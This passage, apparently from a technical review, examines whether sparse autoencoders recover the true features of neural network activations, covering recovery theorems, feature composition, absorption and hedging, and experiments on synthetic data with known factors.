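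The same paper by Garg and colleagues distinguishes two vectors for each feature. The network adds one to the activation when the feature is present, and the other reads the feature's value back. To read "cat" with little interference from "happy", the vector that reads "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the one that adds "happy". The two adding vectors can still be almost parallel, and the vector that adds "cat" can even be almost perpendicular to the one that reads it. Neither arrangement is possible if all the vectors have length 1 and the error is small. In an SAE, the decoder holds the adding vectors and the encoder holds the reading vectors, so a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ without either being wrong.

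### Whether there is a sparse code to recover

Every recovery theorem above assumes that the activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of vectors, and none provides evidence for this assumption. Peng and colleagues say that Theorem 1 does not prove that atomic features exist, and that one could even take its strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption. This reading is fair, because if the assumption implies a single best dictionary and well-trained SAEs keep finding different ones, then either training is failing to find it or the assumption is false.

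It is hard to tell which. Checking the spark condition is NP-hard in general, and no known procedure does it efficiently for large dictionaries. Theorem 1 also applies only when activations are reproduced exactly, and SAEs leave some of each activation unexplained. Garfinkle and Hillar allow for errors, but only below a limit that depends on the true dictionary and is impractical to compute in general. Zhou and Klindt's tests show that recovery can be difficult even when all the assumptions hold. On synthetic data with a unique sparse code, a supervised sparse decoder recovered the factors almost perfectly, but unsupervised dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true factors when one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

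Zhou and Klindt regard the question of whether a true sparse process lies behind real data as the largest gap in their theory, and suggest that it may be a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle. Klindt and colleagues offer a way to avoid part of this problem by defining features as properties that some function extracts from the data, rather than as factors that produced it. The mathematics is much the same, but the list of features then depends on the choice of function, which the theory doesn't determine.

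Even when the factors are known exactly, a linear code for them may not be enough to distinguish two scenes. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a picture with a blue triangle and a red square. If the activation is the sum of directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", it is identical to the activation for a blue square and a red triangle. A network that can tell the two pictures apart must represent something more, such as a single feature for "blue triangle". A dictionary that matched the renderer's list of colours and shapes one to one would then leave out what the network uses to distinguish the scenes.

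## Why a sparsity objective can favour other dictionaries

The theorems so far concern dictionaries that reproduce the activations under a fixed limit on the number of active vectors. SAE training instead minimises a combination of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. A dictionary with one vector per factor can therefore reproduce the data perfectly and still score worse than another dictionary that does so with smaller weights.

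### Colours and shapes at fixed intensity

The earlier network with three colours and three shapes has six vectors, which we can assume have length 1 and are all at right angles. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" vectors. Smith used this example to warn that a dictionary with too many vectors could start to include vectors for combinations, such as "blue square".

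With the six factor vectors, a blue square needs two weights of 1, so its L1 norm, the sum of the weights, is 2. In the nine-vector dictionary of combinations, the vector for a blue square is (blue + square)/√2, which has length 1. A single weight of √2 reproduces the activation, so the L1 norm is only √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the nine-vector one has the lower loss at any penalty strength that leaves some latents active.

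No dictionary can reduce the cost below √2 without some reconstruction error. The weighted vectors, laid end to end, form a path from the origin to the activation, and the L1 cost is the length of that path. The path cannot be shorter than the straight line, which has length √2 here. The penalty is therefore lowest when each activation has a dictionary vector pointing straight at it, regardless of which factors produced the activation.

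Both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, so the same data have two valid sparse descriptions, one with k = 2 and one with k = 1. The six factor vectors are independent, so they satisfy the condition for k = 2. Among the nine combination vectors, the smallest dependent set has four members, because a blue square plus a red circle equals a blue circle plus a red square. That gives a spark of 4, which is more than enough for k = 1.

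Choosing the right dictionary size may not help either. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers two colours and two shapes, which are four factors and form four colour-shape combinations. An SAE with four vectors could learn either set, but the post argues that it will learn the combinations because each input then needs only one active latent instead of two. Adjusting the penalty probably won't change this, since any method that seeks the sparsest description of the whole space will also favour the combinations.

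The post assumes that later layers read colour and shape separately. If so, the combinations describe the activations well but are not the variables the network uses. One layer's activations don't show how later layers use them, so they are not enough to determine which variables the network uses.

When inputs have more properties, more dictionaries can reconstruct them. Suppose every input has four independent properties with three possible values each. A dictionary of twelve factor vectors, one for each value, reconstructs an input with four active vectors and an L1 penalty of 4. A dictionary of eighteen vectors for pairs of values, covering the properties two at a time, needs two active vectors and has a penalty of about 2.83. With 81 vectors, one for each full combination, only one is active and the penalty is 2. All three dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, and nothing in the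 loss identifies twelve as the right size.

### When the intensities vary

A combination vector can no longer reconstruct the activation exactly once the strengths of its concepts vary independently. Suppose blue has strength s and square has strength t, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and ignore the SAE's constant offset. The best weight for the combination vector is (s + t)/√2, which leaves an error with squared length (s − t)²/2. This averages 1/12, while the squared length of the activation, s² + t², averages 2/3. The combination vector therefore leaves one eighth of the average squared length unexplained, whereas the separate factor vectors leave no error.

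The activations for each colour–shape pair now fill a patch of a plane, as the richness condition requires. The data are still not fully rich, because pairs such as blue and red never occur together, but the variation helps. If a dictionary reproduces every input exactly with two active vectors, each of the nine colour–shape planes must contain two of the dictionary's vectors. A factor vector lies in three of these planes, and any other vector lies in at most one. Leaving out a factor therefore requires three replacement vectors, so a dictionary of nine vectors can omit at most one of the six factors.

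A penalised SAE does not have to reconstruct its inputs exactly, though. At λ = 0.5, with the best weights for each dictionary, the average loss is about 0.385 for the six factor vectors and at most 0.375 for the nine combination vectors, so the objective still favours the combination vectors. It favours the factor vectors when the penalty is small enough.

An SAE with fifteen vectors could include both sets. If s is greater than t, it can use the "blue square" vector for the part that the two strengths share and "blue" for the remainder. Reconstruction stays exact with two active latents, and the average L1 penalty falls from 1 to about 0.80. Adding vectors for intermediate mixtures would lower it further, towards a limit of about 0.77, the average length of the activation. So even when the factors are the right answer, using surplus vectors lowers the L1 penalty, and these vectors may not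 stay dead.

Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the others to zero, so using smaller weights doesn't improve its objective. With a cap of two, the nine extra vectors bring no improvement, because the six factor vectors already reconstruct everything. With a cap of one, the SAE has to use combinations or its errors will be larger.

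### Composition in a two-dimensional network

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on a toy network with two hidden dimensions. Each input had one of two x features and one of two y features. The network stored the x features in opposite directions along one axis and the y features in opposite directions along the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two hidden values, with five penalty strengths and five learning rates.

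In the first data set, the two active features always had equal strength, and the SAEs strongly preferred diagonal vectors, each standing for a pair of features. A commenter on the post objected that the diagonals are the natural description of these data, because all the data lie on them, and noted that the sparsity penalty is √2 with diagonal vectors but 2 with separate feature vectors. The lead author agreed that the SAEs were not really learning "composed features" in this case.

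The second data set is better evidence. The strengths were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, yet the SAEs learned diagonal vectors even more consistently. The L1 penalty explains this result. With vectors along the axes, the penalty is s + t, which averages 1. Diagonal vectors also reconstruct every point exactly, because the unwanted components of two neighbouring diagonals cancel, but their penalty is √2 times the larger of s and t, which averages about 0.94. The same commenter suggested that the diagonals are the principal directions of a uniform square, but that cannot be the reason, because a uniform square has equal variance in every direction.

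The second data set contained enough information to recover the original axes, contrary to another commenter's argument that the SAE could not have found them because its training data contained no information about them. The two coordinates are independent and uniform, hence non-Gaussian, so independent component analysis would recover the axes. The L1 penalty favoured a different dictionary because it suits factors that are absent or weak on most inputs, and here every input had an x feature and a y feature.

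Anders and colleagues also let some inputs contain a single feature. For these inputs, the average sparsity penalty is 0.71 with the diagonals and 0.5 with the axes. If the network stores the features in the same way, the axes have the lower overall penalty once about 22% of inputs contain only one feature. The researchers tried 50% and 75%. At 75%, the SAEs found the true features more often, but not reliably. Since 75% is well above 22%, the remaining failures probably come from training that did not reach the lowest loss. A third commenter had noticed the same problem in the first experiment and suspected that such tiny SAEs get stuck.

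The experiment shows that composition can occur under an L1 penalty even when the strengths vary, but two dimensions are an extreme case. With two features active at a time, no dictionary in a plane can satisfy the spark condition. In a wider layer with colours and shapes at right angles, the unwanted halves of "blue square" and "blue circle" do not cancel, so the combination vectors leave an error.

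### More vectors than concepts

A dictionary can also have more vectors than there are concepts because the network itself stores a concept in several directions. A plain sum of properties doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape, as the picture of a blue triangle and a red square showed. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could record this. One is to represent two objects with descriptions x and y as x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix. If A is a random rotation, the direction for "blue" in the second object is nearly at right angles to the direction for "blue" in the first.

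In an idealised version with m concepts, Wattenberg and Viégas expect a capable dictionary learner to find 2m vectors, two for each concept. They call these duplicates echo features. Echoes leave disentanglement perfect but lower completeness. Subtracting one of the two vectors for toxic content from the activations might not stop the toxic output, because the network could rely more on the other. Wattenberg and Viégas think the way language models copy information between words makes echoes plausible, but leave open whether real networks have them.

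Splitting can happen without any such structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test on points in 100 dimensions drawn from two equally common round clusters. For every penalty weight tested up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. The large dictionary's construction did not depend on the sample, so it was not memorising particular points. It probably did better because 1,000 vectors can describe some of the spread within each cluster, which two cannot. On this reading, favouring the large dictionary is an error only if the two clusters are the only factors and the spread is noise.

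### Absorption

Composition merges factors that are independent of one another. In a hierarchy, a related change of vectors produces absorption, in which a general latent stays silent on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Let a₁ be the vector for "dog" with strength z₁, and a₂ the vector for "greyhound" with strength z₂. Every greyhound is a dog, so z₂ is positive only if z₁ is. For any number μ,

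z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + μz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − μa₁)

The terms containing μ cancel, so both sides give the same activation. The right side uses a different dictionary, in which "greyhound" has the vector a₂ − μa₁.

When μ = −1, the "greyhound" vector becomes a₁ + a₂, and the weight on "dog" becomes z₁ − z₂. If both features always have strength 1 when they occur together, that weight is zero for every greyhound, so one latent is active instead of two and the reconstruction is still perfect. The "dog" latent still fires for all other dogs, so its strongest examples look correct, and a reader would have to check greyhounds to notice the gap.

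Shi and colleagues present the argument as a continuous change from μ = 0 to μ = −1. Writing δ for −μ, the expected L1 cost is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that parent and child are both present and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is. Each step towards full absorption lowers the cost. In this example the two directions are at right angles, so absorption does not depend on superposition.

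Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this proof has limits. It compares dictionaries only within a single family that has one adjustable number, so it does not show that the best of all dictionaries absorbs. It also assumes directions at right angles, strengths of exactly 1 and no constant offsets, and it lets the "greyhound" vector grow longer than 1. The last assumption does not matter much. If the vectors must have length 1, the sparsity penalty for a greyhound is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

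The assumption about strengths matters more. If "dog" is always at least as strong as "greyhound" but their ratio varies, absorption usually doesn't reduce the number of active latents. It still lowers the L1 penalty, from z₁ + z₂ to about z₁ + 0.41z₂ when the vectors have length 1. But if "greyhound" is sometimes stronger, the weight z₁ − z₂ is sometimes negative. An SAE can't produce negative weights, so absorption then causes reconstruction errors. Positive values of μ avoid negative weights, but they raise the L1 penalty and leave both latents active on the same inputs as before.

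### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues think that composition, splitting and absorption largely result from having too few vectors or too low a limit on how many can be active. They compare a dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree", but they would then need a second word, meaning "no sidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. This vocabulary has as many words as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and it takes two words instead of one to describe the tree. Factors that sometimes occur apart therefore put pressure on a dictionary to represent them separately.

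Their Theorem 2 makes this precise for dictionaries with fewer vectors than there are true features. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and rank the features from most to least common. T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all features after the first m. A learned dictionary of size m recovers feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The number C depends on the required accuracy but not on m or the true number of features M. A feature is recovered when some dictionary vector points in almost the same direction as the feature's own vector, and the latent for that dictionary vector is active on almost the same inputs as the feature. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers more of the ranking, starting with the most common features.

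The theorem assumes that every input has exactly K active features and that the learned dictionary may use up to K vectors per input. It also assumes that no feature always accompanies another and that the strengths of the active features vary over the full range from 0 to 1. The learned dictionary must satisfy the restricted isometry condition, and its average error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

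The proof starts with a dictionary that keeps the m most common features and omits the others. Its error is at most K · T(m), so the learned dictionary's error cannot be much larger. If a feature's frequency is far greater than that error, the learned dictionary must reconstruct most inputs containing the feature well. Many different groups of learned vectors could in principle be used to reconstruct inputs with the same set of K features, but restricted isometry forces nearby activations to have similar codes. Within some region, a single group of K learned vectors must therefore reconstruct all these inputs, so it spans almost the same subspace as the true vectors. Intersecting these subspaces for different sets of features then isolates the individual vectors, much as in Hillar and Sommer's argument.

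Coloured shapes satisfy Theorem 2's assumptions about the data when the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, but not when they are fixed. The theorem also replaces the sparsity penalty with a cap equal to the true K, so a dictionary gains nothing by using fewer active vectors. The composition argument depends on that gain, so the two results do not contradict each other, but Theorem 2 does not cover SAEs with an L1 penalty. Even for TopK SAEs, ordinary training does not enforce the restricted isometry condition, which would exclude the fifteen-vector dictionary of colours, shapes and combinations.

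The guarantee is also very weak. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls in proportion to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large gets twice as many. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks towards zero as m increases. The constant C is a bigger problem, because the proof's steps give a value of more than 10¹⁹ even when K is 2, so no dictionary that anyone could train would meet the condition under such a power law. The theorem is evidence of a tendency, but the simulations by Peng and colleagues, which recovered a much larger proportion of the features, are better evidence about dictionaries of practical size.

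Those simulations also tolerated some error in k, but the theorem allows none. This matters because nobody knows K for a real network, and a wrong k can itself make a dictionary mix features.

### Pets, dogs and cats

Hierarchies violate one of Theorem 2's assumptions, because a parent feature always accompanies its child. Theorem 3 deals with families made up of one parent and two children. Each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child, and neither child may be too rare. The condition becomes

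pᵢ ≥ C · T(⌊m/3⌋)

where pᵢ is now the frequency of the whole family, T adds up the frequencies of the less common families, and the division by three allows for three vectors per family. When the condition holds, the dictionary has separate latents for the parent and for each child, active on almost the right inputs.

Theorem 3 does not guarantee the right directions, because in the absorption identity any positive μ gives a different "greyhound" vector without changing when either latent fires. Negative values of μ would cause absorption, but the theorem's assumptions exclude them by letting the child be stronger than the parent. The absorption proof assumes the two strengths are equal, while Theorem 3 lets them vary freely. Which result applies to real networks therefore depends on how strengths behave there, and neither proof provides evidence about that.

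Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect of the budget with "pet" as the parent and "dog" and "cat" as its children. The table shows their example for three perpendicular directions, with dogs and cats equally common. The last two columns give the share of squared length that the dictionary leaves unexplained, the first when both strengths are always 1 and the second when they vary independently between 0 and 1.

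| Vectors for the family | What they represent | Active per animal | Unexplained, fixed strengths | Unexplained, varying strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet" with some "dog" and "cat" mixed in | 1 | 25% | about 33% |
| 2 | "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" | 1 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | "pet", "dog" and "cat" | 2 | 0% | 0% |

With one vector, the latent fires for every animal, so it behaves like a latent for "pet" even though its direction is slightly off. With two, no latent fires for every animal, so "pet" seems to have disappeared. With three, it can return. Peng and colleagues therefore predict that a general feature can vanish as a dictionary grows and reappear when it grows further. They call this effect mesoscale feature splitting.

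The reappearance depends on the last column. With fixed strengths, two vectors already reconstruct everything, so there is no reason to use a third for this family. The reappearance also depends on k, since the three-vector solution needs two active latents per animal. Peng and colleagues found support for the dependence on k in experiments with the first letters of words, where the temporary loss disappeared after they raised k in the smaller dictionaries.

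They call a learned vector that mixes several true ones a molecule. For example, they trained a dictionary of 4,096 vectors on Google's Gemini text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. One latent responded to data transformation, mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. They expressed its vector as a mixture of vectors from a dictionary of 131,072, where these meanings had largely separate latents. Molecules would also explain why an earlier SAE from Anthropic had a cluster of similar vectors for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks. Each could contain the same vector for the region, and on this account the region had no latent of its own because the SAE's sparsity penalty was too strong.

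The "transform" example fits the account, but it relies on the assumption that the largest dictionary's vectors are the true ones. If those are also molecules, the decomposition shows only that one dictionary's vectors can be written in terms of another's. In a second check, Peng and colleagues found that the median cosine similarity among vectors for the first letters of words fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 vectors to 0.008 in one of 131,072, as expected if molecules were breaking up. But the larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents per input (k), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more vectors from that of a higher k.

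## Experiments on data with known factors

With artificial data, the experimenter chooses the true vectors and how often each is active, then trains a dictionary on the resulting sums. The experimenter therefore knows the exact number of factors and can compare every learned vector with the true ones. The experimenter can also change the dictionary size or the sparsity while keeping the other fixed.

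### Measuring recovery

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each true vector, finds the learned vector most similar to it, and averages the results. For true vectors a₁, …, a_M and learned vectors d₁, …, d_m, all of length 1,

MMCS = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ (aᵢ · dⱼ)

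The score works for dictionaries of any size because it ignores learned vectors that are not the best match for any true vector. It therefore doesn't penalise duplicates or spare vectors, and one learned vector can count as the match for several true ones.

Middling scores are hard to interpret. The nine combination vectors for coloured shapes, such as "blue square", each have a similarity of 0.71 with their colour and with their shape, so their MMCS is 0.71 even though none of the six factors has its own vector. A dictionary that recovered 71% of the factors exactly and had nothing resembling the rest would get the same score. Some researchers require one-to-one matching, so that no learned vector counts twice, but the nine combinations would still score 0.71. Counting only matches above a threshold such as 0.8 correctly scores them zero.

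### More vectors than factors

In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) drew 70 random vectors in 50 dimensions and built each data point from three of them, without noise. They then trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 vectors on 300 such points. These points covered at most about half a percent of the 54,740 ways to choose three vectors out of 70. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee would require roughly 219,000 points.

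Dictionaries with somewhat more than 70 vectors recovered the true vectors better than dictionaries with exactly 70. Sulam and colleagues measured recovery by the average squared distance from each true vector to the nearest learned one, ignoring sign. For vectors of length 1, this equals 2 − 2 × MMCS if the similarities also ignore sign. The larger dictionaries also had lower error on new data. Both improvements continued only up to a dictionary size that grew with the amount of data. Beyond that size, dictionaries fitted the training points perfectly but did worse on new ones.

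It is surprising that a larger dictionary improves recovery of the true vectors, because the true dictionary has 70 vectors and reconstructs everything perfectly, so no larger one can do better. However, training can get stuck in a poor solution before finding the true dictionary. One explanation is that a larger dictionary starts with more random guesses, some of which happen to lie near true vectors. Sulam and colleagues tested this by retraining with only the successful vectors, from the same starting points, and recovery got worse. The extra vectors therefore seem to help during training as well as at the start, though the researchers don't have a full explanation.

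The spare vectors were also easy to recognise. In a dictionary of 100 vectors trained on 500 points, each learned vector was either very close to a true one or far from all of them, and the close ones were used much more often. Keeping only the 70 most used gave a better dictionary than training with 70 vectors, the correct number, from the start. This is the most favourable evidence for starting with too many vectors and discarding the surplus, although discarding the right number requires knowing that there are 70 true vectors.

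One of the earliest tests of SAEs on artificial activations, in 2022, gave a similar result. The researchers drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active per input and strengths between 0 and 1. Some factors were more common than others. With a suitable L1 penalty, SAEs recovered almost all the directions when the dictionary had one to eight times as many latents as there were directions, and recovery declined only slowly beyond that. Larger dictionaries needed a larger penalty coefficient, at least partly because the researchers divided the penalty by the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each active latent.

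Noise makes oversized dictionaries riskier. In *Hiding Data Helps*, Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that if each data point includes random noise, a large enough dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the true one without containing the true vectors. Unlike the overfitting in Sulam and colleagues' experiment, this happens even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Making the signal stronger doesn't prevent it either.

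The proof has two steps. First, using 2k true vectors per point, instead of k, makes it possible to fit part of the noise as well as the signal. Second, a very large dictionary can achieve nearly the same fit with only k vectors per point, because it can contain a close approximation to every combination of two true vectors, so each learned vector can replace two true ones.

This theorem doesn't rule out mild oversizing. When the weights have a fixed upper limit, the proof needs a dictionary of about M²d vectors, ignoring constants, which is 245,000 for 70 vectors in 50 dimensions. Sulam and colleagues stopped at 500. The guaranteed recovery error also shrinks in proportion to the variance of the noise. And the theorem shows that a misleading dictionary exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. Sulam and colleagues added noise in one experiment, and the advantage of a larger dictionary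 shrank steadily as the noise increased.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose hiding some of each data point's coordinates, using the visible ones to choose the active dictionary vectors, and measuring the error only on the hidden ones. If the noise is independent across coordinates, fitting the noise in the visible ones doesn't reduce the error on the hidden ones. In their experiments this method improved recovery, and the improvement grew as the dictionary became more oversized. Whether it would help with a neural network is less clear, because whatever a dictionary fails to explain there may well be correlated across neurons.

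### Signs of the right size

A score such as MMCS requires the true vectors, which nobody has for a language model. The 2022 researchers therefore looked for signs of the right size that don't depend on knowing the answer, and found three that worked on their artificial data:

- **Dead latents.** These almost never appeared in dictionaries no larger than the true one, but did appear when the dictionary or the penalty was too large.
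- **Flat losses.** As the penalty increased, both the reconstruction error and the sparsity loss stayed roughly constant over a range of settings, and recovery was good where the two flat ranges overlapped.
- **Agreement with larger dictionaries.** MMCS can also compare two learned dictionaries, with the smaller one in place of the truth. Agreement peaked when the smaller dictionary had the right size and penalty.

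The third sign depends on the true vectors being the same for every dictionary, while incorrect vectors can vary. If a dictionary of the correct size has found the true vectors, a larger dictionary that has also found them will contain a match for each. An oversized dictionary has spare vectors that point in arbitrary directions, and there is no reason to expect a still larger one to contain matches for them.

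None of the signs clearly indicated a dictionary size for a real network. The researchers trained SAEs on a language model with 31 million parameters and layers of 1,024 neurons. Even a dictionary of 102,400 vectors had no dead latents. The losses showed no clear peak, and agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. That is above the 0.14 or so expected from unrelated random directions at the largest size, but far below the near-perfect agreement expected if both dictionaries had found the same list.

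The absence of dead latents could mean that the layer had more than 100,000 features, that the SAEs were using spare latents to fit noise, or that training had stopped too early. In a 2023 update, the researchers favoured the last explanation. They trained SAEs on a much smaller language model, with 64 neurons in the layer, and this time the plots looked much more like those for artificial data. They very tentatively estimated that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features. After labelling a sample, they estimated that about 600 were easy to name, such as one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". This is some evidence that the features of a small network can be roughly counted, but the update was brief and the range spans a factor of two.

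Sulam and colleagues had found another sign that a dictionary is too large, similar to the appearance of dead latents. They counted how often each dictionary used its least-used vector. Across several dimensions and sparsity levels, the count fell sharply as soon as the dictionary had more than the true number of vectors, 70, and they suggested using this drop to find an unknown size. However, every true vector in their data was equally common. If the factors ranged from very common to very rare, the rarest true vectors could be used as seldom as the spare ones, and the drop would be much harder to see.

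Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether a feature count levels off as the dictionary grows. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. Each task is to decide whether a group of four bits contains an odd number of ones. The tasks limit how many meaningful features the network could need. They then trained SAEs with between half and 16 times as many latents as the network has hidden neurons.

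Their count isn't the number of latents in use. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over all inputs, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 10 for ten latents with equal shares and about 1.4 for two latents with shares of 90% and 10%. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept rising at every size tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the SAE splitting single features into arbitrary pieces. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

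Such a plateau shows that additional latents account for little of the activation, but it doesn't show that the others correspond to the network's features. Bereska and colleagues also say that the absolute count depends on the SAE's settings and recommend using it only to compare networks. Without the known limit on the number of features, someone who saw F rising at a coefficient of 0.01 couldn't tell whether the penalty was too weak or the network had more features.

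### Too few vectors

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied dictionaries that are too small to represent every factor in data where the factors are correlated. Each learned vector also takes in part of the omitted factors that tend to occur with its own, so even the factors the dictionary includes are not represented correctly. They call this feature hedging.

Suppose there are two factors at right angles, both with strength 1, and the dictionary has only one vector. The first factor occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur together on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. A vector pointing exactly along the first factor misses the second whenever it occurs, so its average squared error is 0.10. The best vector is proportional to

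a₁ + 0.30a₂

and has an average error of about 0.07. It is slightly wrong when the first factor occurs alone, but much better when both occur. Increasing the sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the second factor never occurs without the first, so the mixed latent fires no more often than the correct one would. The single vector for "pet" with some "dog" and "cat" mixed in, from Peng and colleagues' example, is a case of hedging.

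Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on similar data in 50 dimensions. When the two factors were independent, the latent matched the first one, and the only error was in the constant offset, which absorbed the average of the second. When they were positively correlated without one implying the other, the latent mixed them at a low penalty but not at a high one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second factor, and raising the penalty did not change this. An SAE with two latents recovered both factors perfectly in both correlated cases, even at the low penalty.

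Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, while absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary may therefore not give a usable summary of the full list, because its vectors would be systematically contaminated.

To look for hedging in language models, where the true features are unknown, Chanin and colleagues made two copies of a trained SAE, added 64 latents to one, and continued training both. If the old vectors had been hedging, those in the enlarged copy should lose the parts that the new latents now represent. Chanin and colleagues therefore measured how far the old vectors differed between the two copies along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the result for random directions. On Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, the effect was strongest in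 dictionaries of 4,096 vectors or fewer. It was much weaker in larger ones but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

In one case, a single added latent came to represent stylesheet links in web pages. The existing latent that changed most in the opposite direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Hedging predicts this change, but this is only one example, and the measurement can't show how many more latents would be needed to remove the effect.

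### The right size with the wrong sparsity

Having the correct number of vectors isn't enough if the number allowed to be active is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with 50 factors at right angles in 100 dimensions. The factors were randomly correlated, and 11 were active on average. All the SAEs in the main experiment had 50 latents. They were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents per input averages k but can vary.

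When the SAE was allowed 11 active latents (k = 11), it recovered the factors exactly. With k = 5, every latent mixed several correlated factors, and the latents for common factors were especially distorted. With k = 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. So in this experiment, setting k too high distorted the latents less than setting it too low.

The reason is the same as for hedging, except that there are too few active latents instead of too few vectors. If two factors occur together and only one latent can fire, a latent for one factor alone leaves the other unexplained. Suppose the first factor occurs alone on 40% of inputs and both occur on another 40%, always with strength 1. The correct latents then give an average squared error of 0.4. Turning the first latent halfway towards the second factor reduces this to 0.2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when k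 is too low in this two-factor setting, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

The effect appeared in a smaller experiment with five factors, two of which were active on average. The first factor was correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. Even when training started from the correct solution, setting k to 1.8 mixed the first factor into the other four latents. The mixed-in component was negative when the correlation was negative, and no mixing occurred when there was no correlation.

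This also means that an SAE with a worse dictionary can reconstruct its inputs better. At k = 5, the trained SAE in the larger experiment had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true vectors had 4.88. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity is a standard way to choose between SAEs, but here it would lead someone to choose the trained SAE over the correct one.

The best k also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 factors, the cleanest results came at about k = 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common factors. The latents still showed some hedging. Someone who doesn't know the number of factors therefore has to find k and the dictionary size together, and an error in one changes the best value of the other.

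For data without known factors, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing k by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors. Mixing the same factors into many latents makes those latents' vectors more alike, and on the artificial data the average was lowest at the true value of 11. On two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, similarity rose sharply below about k = 200, and the latents were best at identifying labelled concepts at roughly the same value. But the minimum was sometimes very broad, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At k = 750 they saw signs that k was too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single correct value.

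### Larger tests in 2026

Most of these experiments involve at most a few hundred factors and few complications. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more demanding test, with 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions and about 34 active per input. Of all the factors, 10,880 belong to parent–child hierarchies in which siblings never occur together. The data also has weaker correlations throughout, and base frequencies range from 40% down to one input in 2,000.

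The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of factors, on the grounds that SAEs for language models are always too small as well. None of the five types of SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested recovered the factors perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the factors best but reconstructed the input poorly. They require the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. Another type, which selects latents one at a time according to what remains unexplained, reconstructed the input well, but it did so by exploiting accidental overlaps between the true vectors without learning the vectors themselves.

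It is not obvious which factors an undersized dictionary should contain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same generator, treats the first 4,096 factors as what an SAE of this size should learn and compares trained SAEs with an ideal one containing exactly those. This is a reasonable reference, but hedging is a reason to expect even the best-trained SAE to differ from it, since including parts of the other 12,288 factors can reduce its error.

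*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) tested SAEs with exactly as many latents as there were factors. The factors were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs were trained with the correct sparsity. According to Shi and colleagues' survey, when all factors were equally common, two standard types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 directions had a learned vector with a similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. When some factors were much more common than others, the share recovered ranged from 7% to 43%, depending on the type of SAE. Matching the number of latents to the number of factors therefore did not ensure that an SAE recovered them.

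Korznikov and colleagues also tried four types of SAE on the SynthSAEBench data:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
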